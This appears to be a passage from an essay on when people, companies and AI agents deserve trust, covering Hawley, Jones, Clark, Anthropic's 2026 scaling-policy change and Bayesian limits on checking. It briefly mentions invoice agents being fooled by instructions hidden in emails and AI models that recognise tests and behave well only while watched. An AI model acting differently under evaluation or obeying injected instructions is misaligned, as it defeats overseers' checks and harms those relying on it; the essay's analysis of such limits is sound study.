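| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | No | Yes | No |
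| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's views are consistent, and if the three vote on the purchase, they reject it by two to one. But two of them think the agent is accurate enough, and two think the account would be secure. By their own rule, those two majority views together mean they should make the purchase. A board that recorded the majority view on all three questions would contradict itself.

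List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no method of combining opinions can accept every mix of individually consistent views, give each member equal weight, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

So the board has to give something up. It might vote only on accuracy and security and let the decision follow from the results. The charity then buys an agent that most of its trustees would have turned down, but it can explain the decision coherently to its donors. Predicting what the charity will do next requires studying its procedure as well as its trustees. This doesn't prove that the charity has a mind, and one could still say that the trustees together decided everything when they chose the procedure.

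### Whether only the members matter

An organisation is sometimes trustworthy just to the extent that its people are. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley relies on her students to bring their textbooks to class, and the group is reliable because enough of the students are. But a group can do better than its members. Hawley describes a country fair where the average of visitors' guesses at the weight of an ox was more accurate than the estimates of individual experts. A group can also do worse. A company full of conscientious clerks may lose a charity's complaint because each clerk reasonably thought it was another department's job.

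One could save the simple view by counting more people, such as the managers who divided up the departments. Hawley does something similar, though her question is whether we need to distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability when we talk about groups. She is sure that we need the distinction for individuals, but tentatively concludes that we could manage without it for groups. She leaves open whether groups can be trustworthy, but thinks the burden of proof is now on those who say they can.

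Hawley's argument begins with what groups tell us. When you assert something, you take responsibility for its being true, so lying makes you untrustworthy but talking nonsense in your sleep does not. Suppose a spokesperson tells the treasurer that the company's agent catches forged invoices. She doesn't take responsibility for the claim, because her job is only to express the company's position. Either the company takes responsibility or nobody does, and Hawley thinks we could accept that nobody does. The treasurer can treat the claim like a reading from a complicated machine and ask how often the machine is right. The people who design and maintain the machine are responsible for its accuracy, but none of them has to assert what it shows.

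Hawley agrees that people feel betrayed by organisations. If groups can only be reliable or unreliable, that feeling is misplaced. But people could direct it at individuals instead, even ones they can't identify. You can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door without knowing who did it. A lobbying firm whose staff mislead the public is a harder case, because the staff may be doing what their jobs require. Hawley would blame those who set the firm up or keep it going. If nobody is to blame, we can still resent living in a society whose institutions are so unreliable.

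Her last argument is that we distinguish trustworthiness from reliability in individuals because people have no general duty to be reliable in whatever ways would suit us, and we need a word for the particular ways in which they do have that duty. But we can require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in the respects that matter to us, so "reliable" may be the only word we need for them.

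That may be right about a tax office, but it is less convincing about private companies. The treasurer might take her lunch break when the café next door puts its tables out. She has no complaint if the café changes its hours, but she has a serious one if the payroll firm skips a month. The difference between what a business happens to do and what it owes us seems as useful here as it is among friends. Hawley leaves room for this objection by allowing that the answer may depend on whether an organisation belongs to the state.

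*Trusting groups* (2023) accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof and tries to meet it with a commitment account. On this account, trusting someone means relying on them because we think well of how they decide what to do, and above all of their commitments. This seems a promising answer to Hawley, since it uses an idea she applied to individuals. The treasurer can ask whether the company lets its promises limit its later decisions, and could learn a good deal about this without knowing anything about a particular employee.

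### What a company would need

Competence is the easiest requirement for a company to meet. Much of it lies in procedures, training and records, so the company may be able to do things that none of its staff could do alone.

Goodwill is much harder to attribute to an organisation. Baier later acknowledged that her account of trust between people doesn't extend easily to organisations. A support engineer may wish the charity well, but his manager can overrule him. A company could require its staff to do some of what goodwill would lead a person to do, such as telling customers about overcharges they haven't noticed, but it might adopt that rule to avoid lawsuits.

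Miranda Fricker suggests that a group can give its word if its members have committed themselves to being trustworthy together. Hawley objects that this leaves out too much. If any groups can be trustworthy, a group formed to deceive the public is surely untrustworthy and not just unreliable. Fricker's account could also leave out a company whose employees follow excellent procedures but care only about their pay. Such a company seems able to keep its commitments, so a system for keeping them may matter more than having employees who share them. The system might record what the sales staff promised and make somebody responsible for each promise, with authority to stop a product change that would break it.

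On Jones's later account, the company must also treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act. Alfano and Huijts argue that, for an institution to do this, its decision-makers must first know who depends on them and for what, which is more likely if the chain of communication is short. If the treasurer's report of a forged invoice goes through a chatbot, a contractor and two managers, some of it will probably get lost. Second, the decision-makers must care. Villagers come to care about each other by laughing and grieving together, but the decision-makers in a large company cannot do that with all its customers.

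Jones also thinks that trustworthy people are of limited use if nobody can pick them out. She calls someone "richly" trustworthy to a particular person if they will respond to that person's dependence in at least some matters, and can and will reliably signal which matters those are. Alfano and Huijts extend this to "global rich trustworthiness", which measures how richly trustworthy someone is towards people in general. It varies with whom the trustee responds to, in which matters, and how compelling the trustee finds their dependence. No institution could be richly trustworthy towards everyone.

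They recommend three ways for institutions to come closer to it:

- *Voice* means giving the people affected a real part in decisions.
- *Response* means giving them honest and timely information about what worries them, and not just what the institution would like them to know.
- *Diversity* means having different kinds of people at every level, especially at the top, so that somebody with power is likely to understand the concerns of those who depend on the institution.

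Some of Alfano and Huijts's evidence comes from surveys about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. In one study by Terwel and colleagues, people trusted the decision-makers more if the public had a say as well as industry and environmental groups. In another, letting just one group speak did not increase trust, even if people trusted that group. But these studies measured how much people trusted the decision-makers, not whether they deserved it, and a sham consultation might also raise trust for a while. Alfano and Huijts recognise this danger and describe residents near a new power line in the Netherlands who thought officials had listened to them only to avoid unrest. Giving people a say makes a company more trustworthy only if their objections can change what it does.

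Clark (2024) argues in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* that a company takes on an obligation when it offers its reliability as a reason to act. If I offer you a reason to do something, I should think it a good reason for you. A company can often control whether it is reliable, so telling the charity "you can rely on us to check the bank details" obliges it to be reliable. Clark argues that to be trustworthy, a company must recognise such obligations, reason about them properly and make sure it acts on them.

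Clark thinks an organisation can be trustworthy. On this account, people form an organisation when each offers the others her reliability in following a shared structure for making decisions. The structure sets out what each of them is to do, and their joint obligation to follow it makes them an organisation. The organisation can then act for reasons of its own, such as the fact that an outsider has accepted its offer of reliability.

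Businesses have the further problem that they will often put money ahead of their obligations to those who rely on them. This is because a business, as Clark defines it, is an organisation in a market that needs a financial surplus to survive and distributes the surplus to its members. Clark doesn't think this behaviour is inevitable, but avoiding it would take large changes. A business would have to take much more seriously how it makes people vulnerable by inviting them to rely on it, and make this outlook difficult to change. Its investors would also have to accept the outlook and use their influence accordingly. Clark thinks that some businesses probably are trustworthy, but that the large and powerful ones, whose trustworthiness matters most, are unlikely to be.

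### Changing the staff, the owners and the rules

Clark asks for an outlook that is difficult to change because organisations can change in ways that people can't. A bookkeeper may become dishonest over the years, but nobody can buy her and quickly change her values. A company can replace its staff, its owners can sell it, and its board can rewrite its rules, and each step may be legal and open. After enough of these changes, the charity may be relying on a company that shares little but a name and a contract with the one it chose.

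Commitments best survive changes in ownership or management. A company's new owner usually takes on its contracts, and a public promise does not seem to lapse when the chief executive retires. Responsiveness is less secure, since new managers can close a complaints office in a week. Self-interest may be the least secure. A founder who hopes to keep the charity's business for thirty years has reason to look after the charity's interests, but a fund that plans to sell the company in three years has much less reason to.

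Being able to change is also an advantage. A company can dismiss a dishonest manager and correct a bad rule, and we would hardly call it more trustworthy if it couldn't. The treasurer would want to know who can change the rules, how quickly, and whether anyone who relies on them has to agree. But the harder it is to change a promise, the longer a company may have to keep one that turns out to be a mistake. Anthropic gave this as one reason for dropping a well-known promise in 2026.

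### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would need stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy such models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause without such measures. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood the commitment to mean that the company "would stop building them".

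A footnote also contained an escape clause. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves the strictest safeguards to the second list. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. It kept its existing safeguards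 and promised a report on risks every three to six months, along with a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company also says that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies.

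Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause, so there was great pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the staff made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its core safety commitment and might be following its rivals. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking the commitment would have attracted scrutiny that a frank report on risk will not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if every developer's conduct matters,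 the company should push harder for regulation. Still, they came to see the change more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better for the company to be honest about this.

On the commitment account, whether Anthropic was untrustworthy depends on what it had committed itself to. If we include the footnote, it had promised less than many people believed. Anthropic also says it changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which the strictest safeguards would have applied. But Hawley recognises implicit commitments, and Karnofsky admits that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". If that impression created a commitment, Anthropic couldn't cancel it simply by revising the policy, because people who make promises can't usually release themselves, and the public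 never released Anthropic. The account also implies, oddly, that dropping the pledge makes it easier for Anthropic to be trustworthy from now on, because it has less to live up to.

For Jones, it matters what people were counting on Anthropic to do. If they were counting on it to reduce the overall danger, its main argument is a serious answer to them, because a pause that made everyone less safe would not have helped them. If they were counting on it to stop, it has let them down, though with some warning. Karnofsky thought it better to make the change early than at the last possible moment. By Alfano and Huijts's standards, the new policy does better on response than on voice. The regular reports should give outsiders more information than they had before, but the public has no formal say in changes to the policy. The chief executive and another senior officer propose changes, and the board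 approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The change is least surprising on Hardin's account, which bases trustworthiness on whether it is in the company's own interest to serve ours. Anthropic loses least by pausing when it is well ahead or when its rivals are being equally careful, and these are roughly the conditions under which it still undertakes to delay. On this account, it was probably never trustworthy about pausing alone when that would harm its own interests, whatever it wrote in 2023. Anthropic can reply that it serves the public by staying among the leading companies, where it can do safety research. This may be true, but a company that cared only about revenue would also have good reason to make that argument.

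The policy also has trouble meeting Clark's demand that a trustworthy business make its outlook hard to change. Anthropic lists nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026, though some made only small changes. Karnofsky thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not that every policy should be hard to change. That seems sensible, but someone has to judge whether the reasons are good, and in this case the company's own leaders mostly did so.

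## How one can know that another is trustworthy

Anthropic's leaders at least knew their own reasons for changing the policy. Outsiders have to judge a company from what they can observe, and nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. Similarly, a treasurer can see that a bookkeeper paid last month's invoices, but not what she would do if a supplier offered her a share of an inflated one.

People may also fail to do what they should. In *Introduction*, Dormandy (2020) gives the example of a man who often forgets to wash the dishes when it is his turn. The treasurer can learn what a bookkeeper should do by reading the contract, but it is harder to learn whether the bookkeeper will do it. Evidence helps only if an untrustworthy person would be less likely to supply it than a trustworthy one. A firm handshake doesn't help, because a dishonest bookkeeper can offer one just as easily.

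### Records, incentives and character

The treasurer will probably look first at an applicant's record. Ten years of correct payments are good evidence of competence, and stronger evidence if mistakes would have come to light. But the bookkeeper whose thefts the audits could not catch had a clean record too. A record also covers only the situations that came up, so if nobody ever offered the applicant a bribe, it doesn't show how she would respond to one.

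If a new bookkeeper has no record, the charity's treasurer can start one. Alfano and Huijts recommend that people who can bear the loss try small "test" dependencies, relying on someone a little, mainly to find out what they are like. The treasurer could let the bookkeeper handle only the stationery bills for a month. This would expose a careless bookkeeper fairly quickly, but a patient thief would pay those bills correctly and wait to steal until trusted with a larger sum, such as the rent.

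Knowing someone's incentives helps in situations that no record covers. If the bookkeeper needs a reference in the spring, she has a reason not to steal in the winter, even from an account she has never handled before. But the treasurer has to know all the important incentives, and the decisive one may be a gambling debt nobody has mentioned. Incentives also change, as the army officer found when his posting ended and Trifonov kept the money.

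Baier proposed testing a relationship of trust by asking whether it would be destabilised if each side learned what the other was relying on to keep it going. If it would, the trust fails the test. A treasurer can rely on a bookkeeper's wish for a reference with both of them knowing it, but a bookkeeper who relies on the treasurer never opening the bank statements has to hide this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the truster often can't gather the information for the test without ceasing to trust.

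Signs of good character could be a better guide than incentives, since an honest person stays honest when the incentives change, but the signs are easy to misread. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, cites extensive evidence that people detect deception much less reliably than they think, and deceivers are good at imitating the signs people associate with honesty. People also judge character by how similar someone is to them. Alfano and Huijts describe a study by Meijnders and colleagues in which people put more trust in a journalist's information about genetically modified apples if the journalist shared their attitude to something else, even a cash machine with voice control. Alfano and Huijts think trusting similar people is more than a bias, because people who resemble you are more likely to understand your problems and share your values. If you run a small charity, this may be true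 of a bookkeeper who has run one herself, but a shared opinion of cash machines is hardly evidence that a journalist's information about apples is reliable.

The opposite mistake is to overlook someone because of a stereotype. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones observes that prejudice can make people afraid to rely on someone who would not have let them down, and she calls this a form of disrespect. The best evidence of character is probably a sacrifice someone made when she thought nobody would find out, but the treasurer seldom hears about such sacrifices from anyone except the person who wants the job.

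### Credentials and signals

When the treasurer relies on a credential, she is using someone else's judgement of the applicant instead of her own. An accountancy certificate shows that the applicant once satisfied an examining body. It is better evidence of competence than of willingness to act honestly, because embezzlement often requires some knowledge of accounting.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes real experts from people with a reputation for expertise. On his account, a real expert has more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a subject than the vast majority of people. She must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms, not just more than others, and be able to use her knowledge to answer new questions. A good examining body makes reputation match real expertise, but a layperson may not know which examining bodies are good.

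Even real experts may deserve little deference on some questions. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that both groups have much the same biases. If that is right, an accountant's forecast of next year's donations may be little better than the treasurer's own guess. But this evidence gives no reason to doubt that the accountant can balance last month's books.

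Trustworthy people can also help others recognise that they are trustworthy, which is part of what Jones calls being richly trustworthy. She thinks we want people to show this by their actions, by "walking the walk", rather than by their words. For instance, a new bookkeeper might reconcile the accounts at the end of her first week without being asked.

Jones adds that we cannot avoid signalling something, because people have expectations about anyone in our position. A bookkeeper therefore has to know when to correct the expectations that come with her job title, perhaps by telling the treasurer that she has never run a payroll. To do this she must know the limits of her competence, and Jones thinks that friends, certification boards and watchdogs can help with that. Her admission to the treasurer is also good evidence of honesty, since an applicant who cared only about getting the job would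 probably have kept quiet.

By contrast, insisting on one's good intentions can make people trust one less. Alfano and Huijts describe a study by Terwel and colleagues of how companies and environmental groups argued for storing carbon dioxide underground. People trusted a company less if it gave environmental reasons than if it gave economic ones, apparently because the environmental reasons seemed less honest coming from a company. This suggests that a company selling an invoice agent should admit that it hopes to make money. But a dishonest company could admit this as easily as an honest one, so the admission shows little about how it will treat its customers.

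### Vouching

A bookkeeper who is new to the area can ask someone the treasurer already trusts to vouch for her. As Alfano and Huijts define vouching, that person becomes accountable if the bookkeeper proves untrustworthy. They give two arguments for relying on a person because someone you trust does. The first is that people who are good at something tend to be better than average at judging whether others are good at it. The second is that if someone really cares that you are depending on him, it is hard to imagine him recommending a person he expects to betray you. They think these arguments give the treasurer some reason to trust the bookkeeper, though other evidence can outweigh it.

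The first argument may fail in the treasurer's case. Her friend at another charity, who recommended the AI agent, may be excellent at paying invoices but have no idea how to judge software. Alfano and Huijts allow for this, because their definition of second-hand trust requires trusting both the go-between's own work and the go-between's judgement about who else is trustworthy in the matter.

Recommendations also become less reliable as they pass from person to person. Suppose each person in a chain is 90% likely to be right about the next, and a single mistake is enough to mislead the treasurer. If mistakes are independent, a chain of three has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of containing no mistakes, and a chain of five has about a 59% chance. Alfano and Huijts therefore expect shorter chains to be more reliable in general, although a long chain of careful people might do better than a short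 chain of careless ones.

They also point out that people who risk their own reputation by vouching for a former offender have an incentive to do so only when they have very good reasons. But a manager who wants to get rid of a difficult employee may have an incentive to write her a glowing reference.

Silence can also be evidence, because people in a close community can reason, "If that were true, I would have heard it by now." Alfano and Huijts cite research on computer networks in which almost everyone gets a message even though each member passes it on with a probability of only 0.6 to 0.8. If the local charities often talk to each other, the treasurer can take some comfort from hearing no complaints about a bookkeeper who has worked for several of them. Hearing no complaints about an AI agent released last month would mean much less.

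### Must we have reasons to believe what people tell us?

The references and recommendations the treasurer receives are *testimony*, which in philosophy means anything people tell us. Philosophers disagree about what entitles us to believe it. *Reductionists* think a hearer needs independent reasons to regard a speaker as reliable, and that these must ultimately come from the hearer's own observation, memory and reasoning. Their opponents think a hearer has a default right to believe what people say and needs reasons only to doubt it.

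According to Goldman, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley both defend a default right to trust what others say. Burge thinks we are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason against it, even if we haven't found by experience that people usually know what they are talking about. Foley agrees that other people's opinions can reasonably influence us even when we have no special information that these people are reliable.

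The main argument for a default right is that nobody seems able to meet the reductionists' demand. If you walked around a town to check a map, you would probably rely on the street signs, which are testimony too. Levy makes a similar point about science. The paper that reported the detection of the Higgs boson had over 5,000 authors, and a scientist could verify very few of the results she depends on, even if she did nothing else. This shows that we would know very little without testimony, but not that testimony is reliable, so a determined reductionist could conclude that we know less than we think.

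Goldman suspects that the reductionists' demand is easier to meet than it looks. A small child usually hears people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. She can see that the speaker is looking at the same thing, so she gets a good deal of evidence that people talk about what they know. Goldman makes this suggestion tentatively and mentions an objection. Babies may be able to interpret speech only by assuming from the start that people are talking about what they can see, in which case they don't discover this.

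Whichever side is right, evidence about the speaker matters. In one of Goldman's examples, you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe him until you open your eyes and see he is wearing a blindfold. Burge and Foley can say that the blindfold defeats your default right to believe him, and a reductionist can say it removes your evidence, but they agree that you should stop believing him.

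The dispute therefore matters most when we know nothing about the speaker. Jones thinks the right default varies with the subject and the social climate, which seems more sensible than a single rule. The treasurer can simply believe a stranger in the street who tells her the way to the station, but not a stranger who emails her new bank details for the landlord.

Paul Faulkner has a different explanation of why it can be reasonable to believe a speaker. By depending on someone to tell the truth, you give him a reason to do so, so your trust helps to justify itself. The reason is about what he ought to do and is not evidence of what he will do. This explanation fits conversations between friends, but someone who phones the charity with false bank details lies even though he knows that the treasurer is depending on him.

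### When experts disagree

A default right to believe what others say doesn't help someone who hears two experts contradict each other, because she can't be entitled to believe both. Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem. Scientists can judge their colleagues partly by comparing the colleagues' opinions with their own, but a novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to judge the experts by them. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind.

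Goldman compares a novice judging experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can find similar evidence about experts, and hopes that she can.

Suppose one consultant tells the treasurer that a thief could fool the invoice agent with instructions hidden in an email, and another says the agent's safeguards make this impossible. She could listen to them argue, but the better debater may be wrong. She could check their qualifications and ask whether either works for the seller. She would learn most if one of them made a prediction she could test herself. The first consultant might offer to send the agent a harmless forged invoice for a penny. If the agent pays it, the treasurer will know he was right about this attack, even if she doesn't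 understand how it worked.

She could also ask more consultants and go with the majority, but Goldman criticises going "by the numbers". If ten consultants have all copied their opinion from an eleventh, and would have copied it whether or not it was true, they add nothing to what the eleventh said. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions must be independent to add any weight. The principle does seem too strong, because if the ten are good at choosing whom to copy, their choice of the eleventh is some evidence that he is reliable.

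A novice may still need some expertise to use these methods well. She has to know which qualifications are worth having, which conflicts of interest matter, and whether a penny test resembles a real attack. She can probably do better than chance, but perhaps not much better on technical questions.

### How suspicious to be

In July 2020, the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor, known as @sciencing_bi, had died of Covid-19. The professor had told her followers that Arizona State University had made her teach in person during the pandemic. McLaughlin soon admitted that she had invented the professor. Michael Eisen, a geneticist who had helped promote the account, said that "we should have known". The clues included stock photos in posts about the professor's own life and appeals for donations through McLaughlin's payment account.

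Levy disagrees, arguing that the clues look damning only to someone already suspicious. McLaughlin had claimed to be in a relationship with the professor, and a woman hiding from her employer might well use stock photos and her partner's payment account.

Levy argues that people can't easily make themselves slightly less trusting, because evidence about other people is usually ambiguous, and if we go looking for signs of dishonesty, we will find them. Nervousness looks like guilt, confidence like an act, and kindness like manipulation. Each doubt makes the next more likely, so a little extra caution ends in complete distrust. Because most people are honest, this will lead us to reject more honest people than frauds. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 accounts are fake, and that a suspicious reader rejects 80% of the fake accounts and 10% of the genuine ones. She would reject 8 fake accounts and 99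 genuine ones. Levy adds that this would especially harm minorities, who already struggle to be believed and whom hoaxers like to impersonate.

Levy thinks we should trust by default in well-functioning networks and rely on *implicit vigilance*, the automatic monitoring that makes us notice when something is wrong. To the objection that fraud will grow if people are too trusting, he replies that implicit vigilance adjusts as fraud increases. For example, most academics have learned to ignore invitations from journals they have never heard of. He accepts that default trust would stop being worthwhile if fraud became common enough.

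His view implies that people can be right to trust or doubt someone without being able to give their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a dispute between internalists, who think the truster must have access to her reasons, and externalists, who think it is enough that a reliable process produced her trust. An experienced treasurer may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why, and it seems sensible for her to hold the payment. But prejudice can feel the same, and if she never has to give a reason, she may never learn whether her suspicion came from experience or prejudice.

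Levy's argument is strongest against judging people by ambiguous signs, and it doesn't count against checks that require no such judgement. If the charity phones the number it already has whenever a supplier changes bank details, nobody needs to decide whether an email looks suspicious, and no honest supplier gets rejected. This leaves open whether such checks are compatible with trusting the suppliers. Academic networks can also correct a hoax after it happens, whereas a charity may never get its money back.

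### What passing a check is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a check should change the treasurer's mind. Suppose she is 80% confident that a bookkeeper is trustworthy, so the odds are 4 to 1. A trustworthy bookkeeper passes each check with probability 0.99, because even honest people make mistakes, and an untrustworthy one passes with probability 0.5. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the results are independent of one another for each kind of bookkeeper, ten passes multiply the odds by 1.98¹⁰, or about 926. This raises the odds to about 3,700 to 1, so the treasurer should be 99.97% confident.

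But some untrustworthy bookkeepers may know when a check is happening, and some AI models can recognise a test. Suppose that one untrustworthy bookkeeper in five recognises every check and behaves just like a trustworthy one while it lasts. The probability that an untrustworthy bookkeeper passes *n* checks is then 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ. To find how much *n* passes multiply the odds, we divide the probability for a trustworthy bookkeeper by this one:

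0.99ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5/0.99)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the result approaches 1/0.2, or 5, but never reaches it. The odds can't rise above 20 to 1, so the treasurer's confidence can't rise above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

| Checks passed | Confidence if nobody recognises checks | Confidence if one untrustworthy bookkeeper in five does |
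|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 88.8% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 95.2% |
| 20 | Over 99.999% | 95.2% |

For example, 100 applicants might include eighty who are trustworthy, sixteen who are untrustworthy and don't recognise checks, and four who are untrustworthy and do. Repeated checks weed out the sixteen, but they can't separate the four from the eighty. In general, if a fraction *s* of untrustworthy trustees can recognise the checks, passing any number of them can multiply the odds that a trustee is trustworthy by at most 1/*s*.

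A different kind of check can raise the treasurer's confidence above this ceiling, which more checks of the old kind could not do. If she finds one that even the four can't recognise, and they pass it only half the time, a single pass raises the odds from 20 to 1 to nearly 40 to 1, and her confidence to about 97.5%.

The ceiling assumes that the four slip as often as honest people do. If they never slipped during a check, a very long clean record would start to look suspicious. After 200 passes in a row, the treasurer's confidence would be about 73%, lower than where she began. In practice, she is unlikely to know honest people's error rate well enough to draw this conclusion.

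### How often a trustee fails

Even an honest trustee makes mistakes, so the treasurer may also want to know how often. If she has seen *n* trials without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, *n* successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

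A trial month with 30 invoices and no mistakes therefore shows only that the agent's error rate is probably below about 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the treasurer would need 300 invoices without a mistake, or ten months' worth.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- Every trial has the same chance of failure, and one result doesn't affect another.
- Future cases will resemble those in the trials.
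- The trustee behaves the same way during the trials as at other times.
- Somebody would have noticed any failure.
- Nobody has picked out a lucky run and left out the rest.

The second assumption fails for the charity's trial if thieves start sending invoices with new bank details, which were rare before. If one invoice in a hundred is like this, she would have to wait about 83 years to see 300 of them. She could make up some herself, but the agent might recognise them as tests.

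### Who checks the checker?

So far the treasurer has known for certain whether the bookkeeper passed. In practice, an auditor often tells her, and then she has to trust the auditor. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the auditor would report a pass whatever he found. An untrustworthy bookkeeper then has at least a one in twenty chance of getting only clean reports, so no number of clean reports can multiply the odds that the bookkeeper is trustworthy by more than 20. If the treasurer starts out 80% confident, the reports can raise her confidence to at most about 98.8%.

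She could ask a regulator about the auditor, but then she would have to trust the regulator, and so on. The regress can end only with something she checks herself or accepts without checking. If Burge and Foley are right, she may sometimes take a checker's word by default, but that is hard to recommend if the bookkeeper chose the checker.

Using several independent checkers can limit the problem. If two auditors each have a one in twenty chance of passing someone untrustworthy, and these chances are independent, both will pass that person only once in 400 times. Two passes could then multiply the odds that someone is trustworthy by up to 400. But if the same firm trained both auditors and they want to keep the same client, they may make the same mistakes, and the second adds little. Checkers with different interests help. Alfano and Huijts describe an experiment by Ter Mors and colleagues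 in which people thought information was of higher quality when it came from an oil company and an environmental group together than when it came from either alone. This seems reasonable, because an error that suits the oil company probably won't suit the environmental group, although both could miss an error that neither understands.

The treasurer doesn't have to trust any particular checker if anyone can repeat the check. If she doubts that the bookkeeper's figures add up, she can add them up again. But someone has to do the checking, and Levy notes that even in mathematics, only people with a special interest in a problem will check every line of a long proof, while others take it on trust. Repeatable checks also make it harder to raise the limit on how much confidence checking can justify, because a trustee can learn to recognise a check whose method is public. The checker could keep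 the method secret until after the check, but it would then surprise trustees only once.

The treasurer can also look for a checker who has something to lose, such as an auditor who would forfeit his licence or have to pay damages for a bad audit. She doesn't need to understand the audit to benefit from this, but the auditor has to believe that a bad audit will come to light and hurt him more than losing the client would. The treasurer also ends up relying on a court or a professional body to enforce the penalty.

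For ordinary bills, she can combine these methods with little effort by comparing the bookkeeper's ledger with the bank's statements and the suppliers' reminders. The bank and the suppliers keep separate records, anyone at the charity can repeat the comparison, and the landlord will complain if his rent doesn't arrive. Complaints won't reveal an invented supplier, though, so someone may still have to visit the printer's address to check that there is a print shop there.

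## What tests and records show about AI agents

The treasurer can't look inside a bookkeeper's head, but an AI agent is a computer program, and anyone with access can examine every step of its calculations. So perhaps we can find out whether it deserves trust by looking at how it works.

Philosophers call this approach *transparency*. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines it as the view that you are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown how the algorithm got there and you have reason to believe that account. The main alternative is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed for computer simulations and Durán later extended to machine learning. It holds that you are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time, even if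 you don't know how it does so. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, and not by luck from a bad one, the next cup is likely to be good too.

Reliabilists have given up on complete transparency because nobody can achieve it. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, but as Durán and Pozzi point out, no person or team could stop a large neural network partway through a calculation and describe its entire state, let alone predict what it will do next.

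### Signs of a reliable algorithm

If we can't look inside, we need some other way to tell which algorithms are reliable. Durán and Formanek suggest four sources of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics it is based on. Validation compares its results with the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several quite different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other represented whole populations and the travel between them.
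- *A history of successes and failures.*
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak on its own because experts can have idiosyncratic views.

Durán now sorts such evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, sound use of scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. For an agent that processes invoices, these might be how accurately it handles sample invoices, whether it follows good accounting practice, and what auditors and banks concluded after examining it.

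Durán's test case shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features such as the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that if you picked one photo from each group, it would rate the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán treats the score as the share of photos the network classified correctly, which isn't strictly what it measures. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing a stranger is a criminal. The network used no scientific understanding of crime, so it had only the first type of indicator.

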